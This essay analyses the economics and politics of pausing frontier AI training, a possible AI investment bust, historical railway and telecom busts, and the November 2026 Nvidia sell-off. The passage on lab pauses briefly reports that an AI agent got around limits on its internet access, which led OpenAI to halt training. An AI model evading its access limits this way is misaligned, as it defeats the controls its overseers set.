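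Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would be closer to a halt on releases than to a cap on training.

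Self-interest helps explain their support, since a laboratory loses much less by slowing down when its rivals slow down too. A joint slowdown might suit the leading laboratories, which could spend less on training without falling behind one another. OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection so that competitors can share information, which would make some kinds of coordination easier. But self-interest is not the whole explanation. In July, employees of frontier laboratories had published an open letter about the pace of development, and some of Amodei's proposals would restrict Anthropic's own research.

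*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed up in November with principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. A company would find it much harder to abandon a legal speed limit than a promise.

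The laboratories have also stopped some of their own work. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI stopped more of its training in late September, after an agent had got around limits on its internet access. Both companies were growing very fast at the time, so the prospect of more revenue did not prevent them from stopping. But the August pauses were short, covered only part of each company's work, and let customers keep using the existing models. They are evidence that a laboratory will accept a small cost after a frightening incident, but a binding limit lasting several years would cost far more.

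Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China. On September 29, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves instead, through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and doesn't limit how quickly the companies can improve their systems.

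The accord let the administration respond to public concern without threatening investment, which fits Hall's argument. But the accord is equally consistent with Trump's concern about China, so it does not establish how much of the obstacle is financial.

### How resistance changes during a long pause

A training cap and a building halt would create different opponents, whose losses would change differently over time. Suppose AI laboratories earn $100 billion a year, and their revenue would grow 50% a year without a cap but 10% with one. Suppose also that a building halt costs builders and suppliers $100 billion in its first year, and that each year they replace 40% of the remaining loss with other work. These growth and replacement rates are illustrative.

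| Year of the pause | Laboratory revenue without a cap, $ billion | With a cap | Income forgone under the cap | Builders' loss under a building halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 110 | 40 | 100 |
| 2 | 225 | 121 | 104 | 60 |
| 3 | 338 | 133 | 204 | 36 |
| 4 | 506 | 146 | 360 | 22 |

The income forgone under the cap is nine times as large in the fourth year as in the first. Shareholders would take most of this loss at the beginning, when share prices fell. Investors who bought later at the lower price would have lost nothing, but they would still make a great deal of money if the government lifted the cap. The reward for ending a cap could therefore keep growing even after the original shareholders had sold. It would grow more slowly if investors came to doubt that lifting the cap would restore the old growth rate.

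A training cap would also leave its main opponents with money to spend. Anthropic could probably earn a profit from its existing models if it could cancel its orders for computing capacity or put that capacity to other uses. As weaker developers reached the limit, the leading laboratories would have more reason to want it raised. Chipmakers and data-center builders would lose some influence as they wrote off projects and found other customers, but they would be only part of the opposition. Pressure to raise the cap should therefore grow on balance, especially after the first two or three years.

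Opposition to a building halt should at first shrink more than it grows. Electricians would move to other projects, manufacturers would find other orders, and lenders would recognize their losses and put new money elsewhere. Some powerful companies might benefit. Luria argued that slower construction could ease the hyperscalers' cash flow problems, and analysts quoted by Reuters think it could also raise the value of the hyperscalers' existing data centers. Companies that profit from a shortage of data centers would have less reason to fight the halt.

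That could change if the halt covered the whole country and demand for AI kept rising. Laboratories and their customers would pay more each year for scarce computing capacity and would replace the builders as the halt's main opponents. A halt in one state is less likely to have this effect, because developers can build elsewhere. Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election*, quote an investment adviser who expects Texas projects with neither power nor permits to go to "Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere".

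Opponents of a halt persist for longer if they expect it to end soon. According to Morning Energy, waiting costs a developer less than $1 million per megawatt before construction begins. A year with chips delivered but no power costs $8.4–14.7 million per megawatt, or $8.4–14.7 billion for a 1,000-megawatt site. A developer that hasn't started building can keep its land and lobby for the halt to end on time, while one with idle chips will fight the halt immediately. Exempting half-finished sites would therefore help a government avoid its most desperate opponents, but a short deadline would encourage the other developers to wait.

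How long a slowdown lasts also depends on its legal form. An executive order is easy to issue and withdraw, as both Abbott's freeze and the June restrictions on Anthropic showed. A law is hard to pass, but the Senate's 60-vote requirement, which helps opponents block it, would also make it hard to repeal. Lobbying may therefore be better at preventing a statutory pause than at ending one. But a hostile president could enforce the law weakly, and a law with an expiry date would lapse unless its supporters could pass it again.

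### Which pauses money blocks most strongly

A halt in AI services would face the strongest financial opposition. Laboratories would lose their income at once, many borrowers would default, and businesses that relied on AI in their daily work would join the opposition. A nationwide construction halt that included half-finished sites would face the second strongest. Resistance would be fierce in the first months, when workers had not found other jobs and expensive equipment stood idle, but a government that survived those months might find the halt easier to continue.

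Laboratories can easily accept a halt to new releases for a few weeks. If it lasted for years, they would probably fight it harder than a training cap, because a cap would at least save them some of the cost of training new models. State moratoria on projects without permits face the weakest economic resistance, as the midterms showed, but they would also do the least to slow AI.

Customers would have little reason to oppose a training cap at first. Investors and chipmakers would resist it strongly, and their losses might be enough to deter a president who judged himself by the stock market. If a government did impose a cap, economic pressure would probably make it harder to keep several years later, when lifting it would bring in the most income.

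## What an investment bust would do to the economy and to AI development

Investors could end the AI construction boom without government action. By late November 2026, forecasts of how an investment bust would harm the United States ranged from slower growth to a financial crisis.

### Would it cause a recession?

Jason Furman is the most optimistic forecaster. *What if the AI bubble bursts?* (2026), Sofokleous10's summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that he thinks a 30% fall in share prices and a complete halt to data-center construction would not necessarily cause a recession. His main reason is that companies import so much of the equipment.

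A rough calculation shows how much room for error this leaves. Suppose the economy would otherwise grow by 2% and the hyperscalers would spend $1 trillion on capex. Suppose shares are worth $72 trillion, as in McCluskey's model, and American households own 70% of them. A 30% fall in share prices would cost them about $15 trillion. The table shows growth over the next year under different assumptions about imports and the wealth effect.

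| Share of data-center spending that goes on imports | Households spend 1.18 cents less per dollar lost | Households spend 2.7 cents less |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | +0.7% | 0.0% |
| 60% | +0.2% | −0.4% |

With Furman's own import estimate of 75%, the economy doesn't shrink, though it stops growing at the higher wealth effect. The calculation leaves out both the spending that laid-off workers would cut and any help from lower interest rates. Menzie Chinn also expects growth to stay positive if share prices merely fail to recover from their autumn losses, but he warns in Econbrowser that disorder in financial markets could make people and companies spend less.

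Krugman thinks a burst AI bubble would "almost surely" cause a recession, probably worse than the one that followed the dot-com boom. He expects unemployment to stay high for several years even if the recession is short. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, he calculates that shareholders would lose $25 trillion if American shares fell back to their 2019 value relative to GDP. Under the table's assumptions, that loss would reduce household spending by at most $65 billion more than Furman's 30% fall would. The size of the stock-market losses therefore explains little of their disagreement.

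They differ more over how the government would respond. In their discussion on November 12, Krugman predicted that the White House and Congress would fail to agree on any stimulus if a bust came within two years. Furman declined to predict Trump's reaction but recalled that Trump spent aggressively during COVID, according to IBTimes UK. The government also has less room to borrow than it did before the 2008 crisis, when investors held federal debt worth about 35% of GDP. They now hold more than 100%.

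Interest-rate cuts would help housing, but Krugman doubts that they could rescue AI. In *Warning*, he asks whether data centers now under construction will be worth anything in ten years. Lower rates do most for assets that earn money far into the future. Cutting the rate from 5% to 3% raises the present value of a payment due in 20 years by 47%, but the value of one due in three years by only 6%.

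The dot-com bust partly supports both economists. The S&P 500 lost about half its value and the Nasdaq nearly 80%, yet the 2001 recession lasted only eight months. Employment, however, did not return to its earlier peak until 2005. Households are more exposed this time because shares make up about 35% of their net wealth, up from 26% at the height of the dot-com boom.

AI itself could slow the recovery. Furman fears that companies would use a recession to make AI-related layoffs permanent. Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) cites research suggesting that businesses often replace workers with machines during recessions. If they did so again, unemployment could stay high, as Krugman expects, even after a mild recession.

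Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in August 2026 that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies dominated by technology, could fall by as much as 50% if AI spending did not prove worthwhile. NDTV reports that he expected investors to decide within about six months.

His argument depends on the companies that buy AI. Slok (2026), in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, found no sign that AI had raised profit margins outside the technology industry. The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech could take "well beyond* reports his view that AI share prices are based on an expectation that those margins will rise soon. If the gain takes five years instead of five months, he expects a painful fall in share prices. For an investor who wants a return of 10% a year, a five-year delay lowers the present value of the same profits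 by 38%.

Profit margins may be a poor test of whether AI is useful, though, because competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers. Slok's forecast is also compatible with Furman's, because the Nasdaq fell much further after 2000 and the recession was still fairly mild.

### Whether the losses reach lenders

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh is more concerned about loans. He estimates that an immediate collapse would cause losses of about $50 billion on data-center lending. If borrowing grew as he expects and the collapse happened about two years later, the losses could reach $2 trillion. Sky News Arabia stresses that this scenario is conditional and excludes losses on shares.

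The larger figure, $2 trillion, looks high. If lenders lost half of what they were owed, they would need to have lent $4 trillion to lose that much. That is almost as much as the $4.2 trillion that the five largest data-center owners, including Oracle, are likely to spend on capex by the end of 2029. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, cites a Morgan Stanley projection of only about $1.15 trillion of borrowing for hyperscalers' extra computing needs between 2025 and 2028. Companies have raised their plans since that projection, and AI laboratories borrow too, but lending would still have to grow extremely fast to reach $4 trillion. Even a quarter of the $2 trillion would be ten times the losses he expects from an immediate collapse.

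Losses on loans can do much more harm than losses on shares. A household that loses a dollar on shares might spend one to three cents less. If a bank that holds $10 of capital for every $100 of loans lost a dollar of capital and could not replace it, it might have to cut lending by $10, including loans to companies unconnected with AI.

American banks could probably absorb a $50 billion loss, since they earn more than that in a typical quarter. Private-credit funds have made many of the loans, so the banks would not bear all of it. Social Europe finds little evidence that banks and insurers are heavily exposed to AI shares. But some large banks have reached their internal limits on data-center lending, according to The Decoder. Jeremy Stein, a Harvard economist and former governor of the Federal Reserve, warns that nobody fully understands the financial links around the industry.

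In November 2026, most of the visible damage was still to shareholders and AI companies. *AI Bubble Update*, in Jared Bernstein's newsletter econjared, observed that a lot of wealth had disappeared while the wider economy held up. The National Memo's *The AI Bubble Is Now Deflating Fast* reported that Oracle's bonds had yields typical of risky borrowers. If ordinary manufacturers and home builders also began to have trouble borrowing, a severe recession would become much more likely. As long as only AI companies paid more to borrow, Furman's forecast would remain the more plausible one.

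### What would stop

Companies that depend on outside money would have to stop expanding first. American venture-capital funds put more than $400 billion into start-ups in the first half of 2026, almost all of it into AI. An AI laboratory whose sales did not cover its costs would have to shrink, sell itself to a richer company or close. Specialist computing companies and data-centre developers without a wealthy tenant would struggle to start new sites.

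Krugman predicts in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* that companies will postpone or cancel many announced projects because lenders are losing confidence. That seems likely for the most ambitious plans, but the hyperscalers could keep building on a large scale. Brill forecasts that their free cash flow will be about −$200 billion in 2027, which, with capex of about $1 trillion, implies operating cash flow of around $800 billion. They could therefore spend more than they did in 2026 without borrowing.

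Some of that cash comes from AI customers who might run out of money. If a quarter of the cash disappeared, the hyperscalers could still afford about $600 billion of capex, well above their 2025 spending, but their shareholders might not allow it. Mint's *Has the AI bubble already burst?* (2026) describes how falling share prices could make companies cut investment, which would hurt suppliers and lenders and reduce demand further. The hyperscalers' willingness to keep spending could therefore matter more than their ability to borrow.

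### What would remain

A trained model is a computer file, so it does not wear out or disappear when its owner goes bankrupt. Creditors could sell it to another company, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could keep using it. In Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, the writer Patrick McKenzie argues that future developers will never have to start from anything worse than today's models. Furman says in Krugman's *Bubbel Trubbel* (2026) that older models are good enough for most purposes.

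Selling access to existing models might also keep some laboratories in business. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* disputes this, claiming that AI companies lose money on almost all their users and have begun to offer discounts of up to 75%. Anthropic's accounts suggest otherwise, since serving paying customers cost about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. After a 75% discount, a customer would still pay 25 cents for a dollar's worth of service that cost 15 cents to provide. But the remaining ten cents would not cover Anthropic's staff and other costs. The 15 cents is also an average, so some heavy users could cost more than they pay, and OpenAI may have many more of them.

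Researchers would remain too, though perhaps in different jobs. Many of them own shares in their employers, so a bust would reduce their wealth and might persuade some to leave. Profitable companies could hire those who lost their jobs. But if a laboratory closed, a lot of work could still be wasted, because its researchers' new employers would not automatically get its data, code or unfinished models.

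### Cheaper computing on aging chips

Surviving developers could benefit from other companies' losses. In the earlier example of a $10 billion data center, the building and chips sold for $4.2 billion after a default. The new owner would need less than half the original profit to earn the same percentage return, so it could charge much lower rent. If the price of computing halved, a laboratory with $1 billion to spend on training could buy twice as much.

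The benefit would not last. If the computing used for the largest training runs had been growing fourfold each year, doubling it would be equal to only six months of that growth. If the laboratory also had to halve its budget, it would gain nothing.

Chips also lose value quickly. Faster ones displace them every two or three years, according to Chicago Booth, and Bernstein says they wear out after five or six. Companies bought so many chips in 2025 and 2026 that most of their chips would still work three years after a bust. Many would then fail around the same time, unless companies had kept buying replacements.

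Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt site for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion going to computing equipment, $2.2 billion to the building and $0.4 billion to the power connection. A buyer who bought the site cheaply would have to replace the computing equipment, which makes up more than two-thirds of the original investment, within about six years. The building could also need expensive changes, because newer chips use more electricity and need stronger cooling. The power connection might keep its value best, since getting one can take years.

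### Railways and fiber

The British railway bust of the 1840s and the American telecommunications bust around 2000 both left useful equipment behind. The investment figures in the table are approximate.

| | British railways | American telecommunications |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment before the boom | £6 million (1844) | $55 billion (1996) |
| At the peak | £44 million (1847) | $120 billion (2000) |
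| After the bust | £10 million (early 1850s) | Under $60 billion (2003) |
| Fall in share prices | About two-thirds (1845–1850) | Nearly 80% for the Nasdaq (2000–2002) |
| Recovery of share prices | Still well below the peak in the early 1850s | Nasdaq regained its peak in 2015 |
| Recovery of investment | Still below the peak in the next boom, in the 1860s | Still below the peak two decades later |

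British railway investment kept rising for two years after share prices began to fall, and peaked at about 7% of national income, roughly three times the hyperscalers' 2026 capex as a share of American GDP. Companies could keep building because investors had bought shares with a small deposit and owed the rest on demand. Today's purchase commitments and half-finished data centers could similarly keep the supply of computing growing for a year or more after a bust began.

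Railway companies abandoned roughly a third of the lines that Parliament had approved, but still expanded the network from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to more than 6,000 in 1850. Passenger journeys more than doubled. Shareholders did badly because the new lines earned less than expected, but the public still had the railways.

The fiber-optic cables of the 1990s took longer to fill. By common estimates, telephone and internet companies were using less than 5% of American long-distance fiber in 2001 and 2002. If traffic had doubled every year, it would have taken a little over four years to fill the rest. But a lot of fiber stayed unused for longer because engineers learned to send more data through each strand.

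The surplus made long-distance capacity very cheap, which helped later businesses such as online video. New owners bought networks for a fraction of what they had cost. Global Crossing had spent billions of dollars on cables before it went bankrupt in 2002, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Equipment suppliers did much worse. Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directed internet traffic, did not regain its March 2000 share price until December 2025.

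Unused AI chips can't stay useful for decades, as fiber and railway track can, so a surplus of chips would help only if developers could use it soon. They may be able to, because AI companies have often been short of computing power, whereas the fiber companies had built far ahead of demand.

An investment bust can also hurt lenders. Heavy borrowing by American railroads contributed to the Panic of 1873, which led to bank failures and a long depression. The crisis delayed the growth of the rail network but did not end it. Construction took about a decade to pass its 1871 peak, but by 1890 the country had more than twice as much track as in 1873.

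### Earlier collapses in AI funding

AI research has lost its funding before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for the British government, which then ended support for AI at most universities. In 1974 the American defense research agency canceled a $3-million-a-year speech-recognition program at Carnegie Mellon University. Neither group of researchers had many paying customers, so their work depended on a few officials.

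In the 1980s, companies earned money from AI by selling expert systems, programs that applied rules gathered from human specialists. These often ran on expensive computers called Lisp machines. The market for these machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987 because ordinary computers could do the same work more cheaply. Many expert systems were also difficult to update. Governments and companies lost interest, and investment in AI did not return to a comparable scale for many years.

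Some research continued through these collapses. In 1986, scientists popularized an efficient way to train neural networks, the technology behind today's models. But they didn't have enough data and computing power to show what the method could do until the 2010s.

Modern AI laboratories have far more revenue than their predecessors, but the collapse of the Lisp machine market shows that revenue can disappear quickly when customers find something cheaper. If open-weight models became good enough for most work, the leading laboratories could lose the income that pays for their research even as AI use grew.

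### How long AI development might fall behind

How long a bust would delay more capable models depends largely on the extent to which progress requires ever larger spending. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that sustaining the recent growth in computing requires exponentially more capital. Railways could stay useful for decades without another boom, but today's data centers can support ever larger training runs only if someone keeps expanding them.

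Suppose that before the bust, the computing used for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, and better methods triple the effectiveness of each unit of computing every year. Effective computing then grows twelvefold a year. After the bust, laboratories halve their training budgets and keep them there, but better chips still give them 40% more computing per dollar each year. The table shows how much effective computing the laboratories would have after three years if methods kept improving as fast, and if methods improved more slowly because researchers had fewer machines for experiments.

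| | Growth in effective computing over three years | Time needed for this at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| No bust | About 1,700 times | 3 years |
| Bust, methods still improve threefold a year | 37 times | About 1.5 years |
| Bust, methods improve twofold a year | 11 times | About 1 year |

After three years, the bust in this example leaves AI one and a half to two years behind where the old pace would have taken it, and the delay keeps growing until budgets recover. The growth rates are only illustrative. Even without a bust, companies might soon have run out of money to sustain the old pace, so the delay would be shorter if measured against what they could have afforded.

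In The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026), the investor Ruchir Sharma predicts that the damage from a bust across the AI industry would be "severe but not permanent" and that AI would keep advancing. A much longer delay is possible if lenders stay cautious for years, customers switch to cheap models, and the hyperscalers decide that frontier research is no longer worth paying for.

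The effect on AI development would also depend on what caused the bust. If share prices fell because competition had made AI cheap, businesses would keep using it and the hyperscalers would still have a reason to develop better models. If they fell because larger training runs had stopped producing better models, cheap chips would not help much, and progress would depend on someone finding a new method.

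## Whether a bust would make a lasting pause easier or harder

A bust would slow AI labs only until investors returned, so a lasting pause would still need a law. The bust would remove some obstacles to passing one, but it would also give governments new reasons to protect the industry.

### Why a pause might be easier

After a bust, shareholders would have less to lose from a pause. In McCluskey's model, AI companies are worth $37 trillion before a pause and lose $16 trillion, or 43%, when it begins. If a bust had already halved their value and a pause then reduced it by the same percentage, the loss would be about $8 trillion. It might be smaller still, because a bust would have removed much of the expected growth that a pause threatens.

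People who have lost half their savings usually hope to get them back, though. A pause would threaten that hope, and voters might resent a missed recovery almost as much as another loss.

A bust would also leave the industry with less to spend on politics. Lobbying would probably not fall much, because it costs these companies so little. Election spending might fall more, since much of it comes from the fortunes of founders and investors. Some election money, including Anthropic's, supports stricter rules, so a bust could weaken both supporters and opponents of those rules.

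Voters would also want somebody to blame, and AI companies were unpopular before any crash. In October 2026, Casar and Representative Maxine Waters drafted a House resolution that cites the crashes of 2000 and 2008 (Casar, 2026). It urges Congress to refuse money or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies that AI losses push toward insolvency, and instead to help the Americans they harm. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reports that the resolution is nonbinding and calls for failing companies to enter bankruptcy. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution, and Sanders told the companies "You won't be bailed out" (Townhall, *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message*, 2026).

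Refusing to rescue AI companies would not by itself limit AI development, because a richer company could buy a bankrupt laboratory's models and keep improving them. Anger at the industry would help a pause only if politicians directed it at AI development as well as at the people who had financed it.

### Why it might be harder

A government that had just worked to revive the AI industry would be reluctant to restrict it. But a rescue can give a government power over the companies it saves. General Motors and Chrysler were surviving on federal loans in May 2009, when the major carmakers accepted a national program to raise average fuel economy to 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016. The government already had legal authority to set such standards, but companies that needed its money were in a poor position to fight them. A president who wanted a pause could make a limit on AI training a condition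 of aid.

People also want growth when the economy is weak. A construction halt would be especially painful when laid-off electricians had few other jobs. Some states would lose tax revenue too. California, where most of the leading laboratories are based, expects a stock-market bust to cause budget deficits of billions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nvidia’s soared on Monday, dipped on Tuesday*.

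But high unemployment can create support for limits on machines. In July 1933, the Roosevelt administration approved a code that limited cotton mills to running their machines for two 40-hour shifts a week. Mill owners and officials blamed overproduction for low prices and lost jobs. The code ended in 1935, when the Supreme Court struck down the law behind it. If companies used a recession to replace workers with AI, as Furman fears, voters might want similar limits, though probably more on the use of AI at work than on the training of new models.

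A crash could also persuade people that AI had been exaggerated and was therefore not dangerous. That conclusion does not follow if competition caused the crash, because a laboratory can go bankrupt while its models are extremely capable. But many voters would simply think that AI had failed. If larger training runs had stopped producing better models, those voters would be partly right, and the case for an urgent pause would actually be weaker.

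### The market fall of November 2026

The S&P 500 reached a record on October 6, 2026, and Nvidia's market value peaked at about $5.8 trillion around the same time. Both then slipped as investors worried about high share prices and the AI industry's borrowing. On October 29, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China called the espionage claims unsubstantiated, and Megaspeed denied wrongdoing.

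According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang acknowledged the affair on November 8 and resigned on November 12, as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. On November 17, the board said it did not intend to bring him back.

Share prices fell much faster after he left. Nvidia reported excellent quarterly results, but its shares lost 23% in the week to Friday, November 20, their worst week since 2008. They fell 13.8% on that Friday, according to The Straits Times' *Wall St ends sharply lower on AI selloff*. The S&P 500 lost 8.6% over the week, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026). That left the index more than 10% below its record, a fall investors call a correction.

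Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to reinstate Huang, and it did so on Monday, November 23. Nvidia's shares rose 31% that day. The S&P 500 gained 4.7%, its largest daily rise since April 2025, when Trump suspended some tariffs after another steep fall. By noon on Tuesday, Nvidia's shares were down again by more than 8%, according to The National.

The table shows how far each had fallen from its October record. The November 20 figures and Nvidia's December 2 figure are calculated from later prices and daily changes.

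| Close of trading | S&P 500 | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| November 20 | −11.6% | About −48% |
| November 23 | −7.4% | −32% |
| December 1 | −5.3% | −34% |
| December 2 | −5.3% | About −36% |

On December 1, Trump told reporters, "We stopped a market collapse with our actions on Nvidia" (Tiarsmith, *Trump Says He "Stopped A Market Collapse"*, 2026). The rebound began on the day Huang returned, but Nvidia was slightly lower on December 1 than on November 23, while the wider index had continued to recover. By then the S&P 500 traded at only about 17 times expected earnings, the lowest ratio since 2023 (The Business Times, *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies*, 2026). Some investors probably bought because shares looked cheap, and might have done so without the Nvidia actions, perhaps after a further fall.

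The episode was also much milder than an investment bust. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, still expected AI investment to grow by about a third in 2027. On December 1, Amazon was seeking another $13 billion from investors. But lenders were less reassured than shareholders. An analyst quoted by Hindustan Times said insurance against default still cost more after Huang's return than it had in late October.

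### What Trump was willing to do

The events of November support Hall's argument about the stock market better than those of June, because this time share prices fell and Trump changed his mind. When Huang resigned, Trump suggested replacing him with Tim Cook, the former head of Apple. He pushed hard for Huang's return only as the market dropped, according to Business Standard. Asked whether the market had influenced him, Trump replied, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term."

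A fall of about 12% was enough to make Trump act. McCluskey expects a two-year pause to lower the index by 28%, so a president with Trump's priorities would face far more pressure to end it.

But Trump did not lift any limit on AI to calm investors. His administration tightened some of its rules during the sell-off. On November 16, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers. On the day Huang returned, it put Megaspeed and six other companies on a trade blacklist. BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026) lists new export curbs among the causes of the sell-off. Governments can evidently keep some restrictions during a market fall when they consider them necessary for national security. But these restrictions mainly affected foreign customers, and the sell-off was short.

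The fall was also unusually easy to address because investors were worried about one company's leadership. Trump could respond by calling its directors, without spending public money. If customers stopped paying for AI, the government could not fix the problem with an appointment and would have to lend, give guarantees, buy shares or place its own orders. South Korea's government came closer to this in the same week, when it prepared a fund to stabilize its stock market.

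### A government stake in Nvidia

Trump has considered having the government buy part of Nvidia. In an interview on November 24, he said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. A week later, the news website Semafor reported that he had raised the idea privately but had not proposed it to the company.

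The precedent for a government stake in Nvidia is Intel, another American chipmaker. In August 2025, the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants and other support it had promised but not yet paid. Nvidia has received no equivalent support that the government could exchange for shares, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. Nvidia was also worth about $3.8 trillion on December 1, so a 10% stake would cost roughly $380 billion.

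If the government owned that much, it would lose money in a pause like any other shareholder. Chipmakers' shares initially fall 56% in McCluskey's model, which would cost taxpayers about $215 billion on paper. The Intel stake gave the government no board seat or governance rights. A stake in Nvidia on similar terms would give officials a reason to oppose a pause but no way to slow the company from inside.

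### Federal backing for OpenAI

An earlier dispute shows how unpopular an open government rescue can be. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might provide a "backstop", meaning a guarantee, for the borrowing behind the company's data centers. This would have let OpenAI borrow more at lower interest rates by moving part of the risk to taxpayers.

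Friar soon said that OpenAI was not seeking such a backstop and that her wording had confused the point. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies, so if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed guarantees for building chip factories in the United States. OpenAI had also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers.

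Sacks's reasoning would justify letting a laboratory fail, but it would not apply to Nvidia, which has no equal replacement. A government could therefore refuse to save OpenAI, say it had kept its promise, and still protect the supply of chips. AI development would continue under other companies.

Government help can also be hard to see. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer borrow law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which use cash or guarantees, and covert ones, which use looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They count as covert a bill to speed up permits for energy projects, looser rules for some data-center debt and a White House request to limit liability for cyberattacks. Trump would probably have supported much of this in a boom too, so calling it all a rescue is too strong. But such measures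 could revive AI construction after a bust without forcing Congress to vote on a bailout.

### How Congress responded

Congress reacted angrily to Huang's return, mostly out of concern about China. He spent about 12 hours with two House committees on December 1. Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% the next day, and the fund manager Jed Ellerbroek said investors had given Huang "a pass, but lawmakers and regulators have not", according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

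On December 3, Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators from both parties attacked him over chips smuggled to China. He said he believed smuggling had occurred but that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Asked about Trump's motives, he said he did not think the president had expected anything in return for his help, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. Nvidia's shares were down only 1.3% that afternoon.

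The hearing was about how to protect America's advantage in AI, as its title shows (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). John Moolenaar, a Republican committee chairman, accused Nvidia of having "endangered America's lead in the AI race" (KIOS 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*). Leaders of both parties wanted to add chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

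The scandal therefore strengthened the wish to stay ahead of China, which is one of the main reasons given against an American pause. But stricter export controls could make a pause safer. If Chinese laboratories had fewer good chips, American ones could go longer without training larger models before they lost their lead.

Proposals to slow AI itself came separately. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Two days later, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and demanded a pause on advanced systems. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. All three were responding to dangers from AI. They still took those dangers seriously after share prices fell, and would have had the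 same reasons to act if prices had been rising.

### Laws after earlier crashes

Congress has passed major laws after several crashes, but none restricted the technology that investors had been funding.

| Law | Time since the crash | Main subject | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act and Banking Act, 1933 | Over three and a half years | Information for investors, the structure of banks, deposit insurance | Mostly survive; Congress repealed the main barriers between commercial and investment banks in 1999 |
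| Sarbanes–Oxley Act, 2002 | Over two years | Company accounts and auditors | In force, with exemptions for smaller companies |
| Dodd–Frank Act, 2010 | Nearly two years after Lehman Brothers failed | Banks, derivatives, mortgages | Mostly in force; Congress relaxed rules for medium-sized banks in 2018 |

Congress moved quickly once a new government took office or a new scandal broke, even though these delays look long. Franklin Roosevelt signed the Securities Act less than three months after becoming president. Sarbanes–Oxley became law five weeks after the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted that it had misstated its accounts by billions of dollars. The Senate passed the final version by 99 votes to 0.

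Investors put large sums into radio, cars and electricity in the 1920s and into the internet in the 1990s. Congress didn't limit the production of radios in 1933 or the growth of the internet in 2002. In November 2001, it even extended a ban on new taxes on internet access. A 1935 law came closer to regulating the technology by forcing the breakup of sprawling groups of electric utilities that had collapsed because of their debts. But the law restricted how people owned power companies, while the government was expanding the supply of electricity.

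Lawmakers focused on what had hurt people financially, such as misleading share offers, false accounts and loans that borrowers could not repay. If they did the same after an AI bust, they would probably regulate circular financing, special-purpose vehicles and the disclosure of purchase commitments.

Financial rules might slow AI a little. Suppose a bank had to fund $16 of every $100 in data-center loans with its shareholders' money instead of $8. If shareholders expected a 12% return and the bank paid 4% on the rest, its funding cost would rise from 4.64% to 5.28%. A financially weak developer might cancel a project if charged the extra 0.64 percentage points, but a hyperscaler could pay it or use its own cash, so such rules wouldn't prevent a rich company from training a larger model.

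### Would AI be different?

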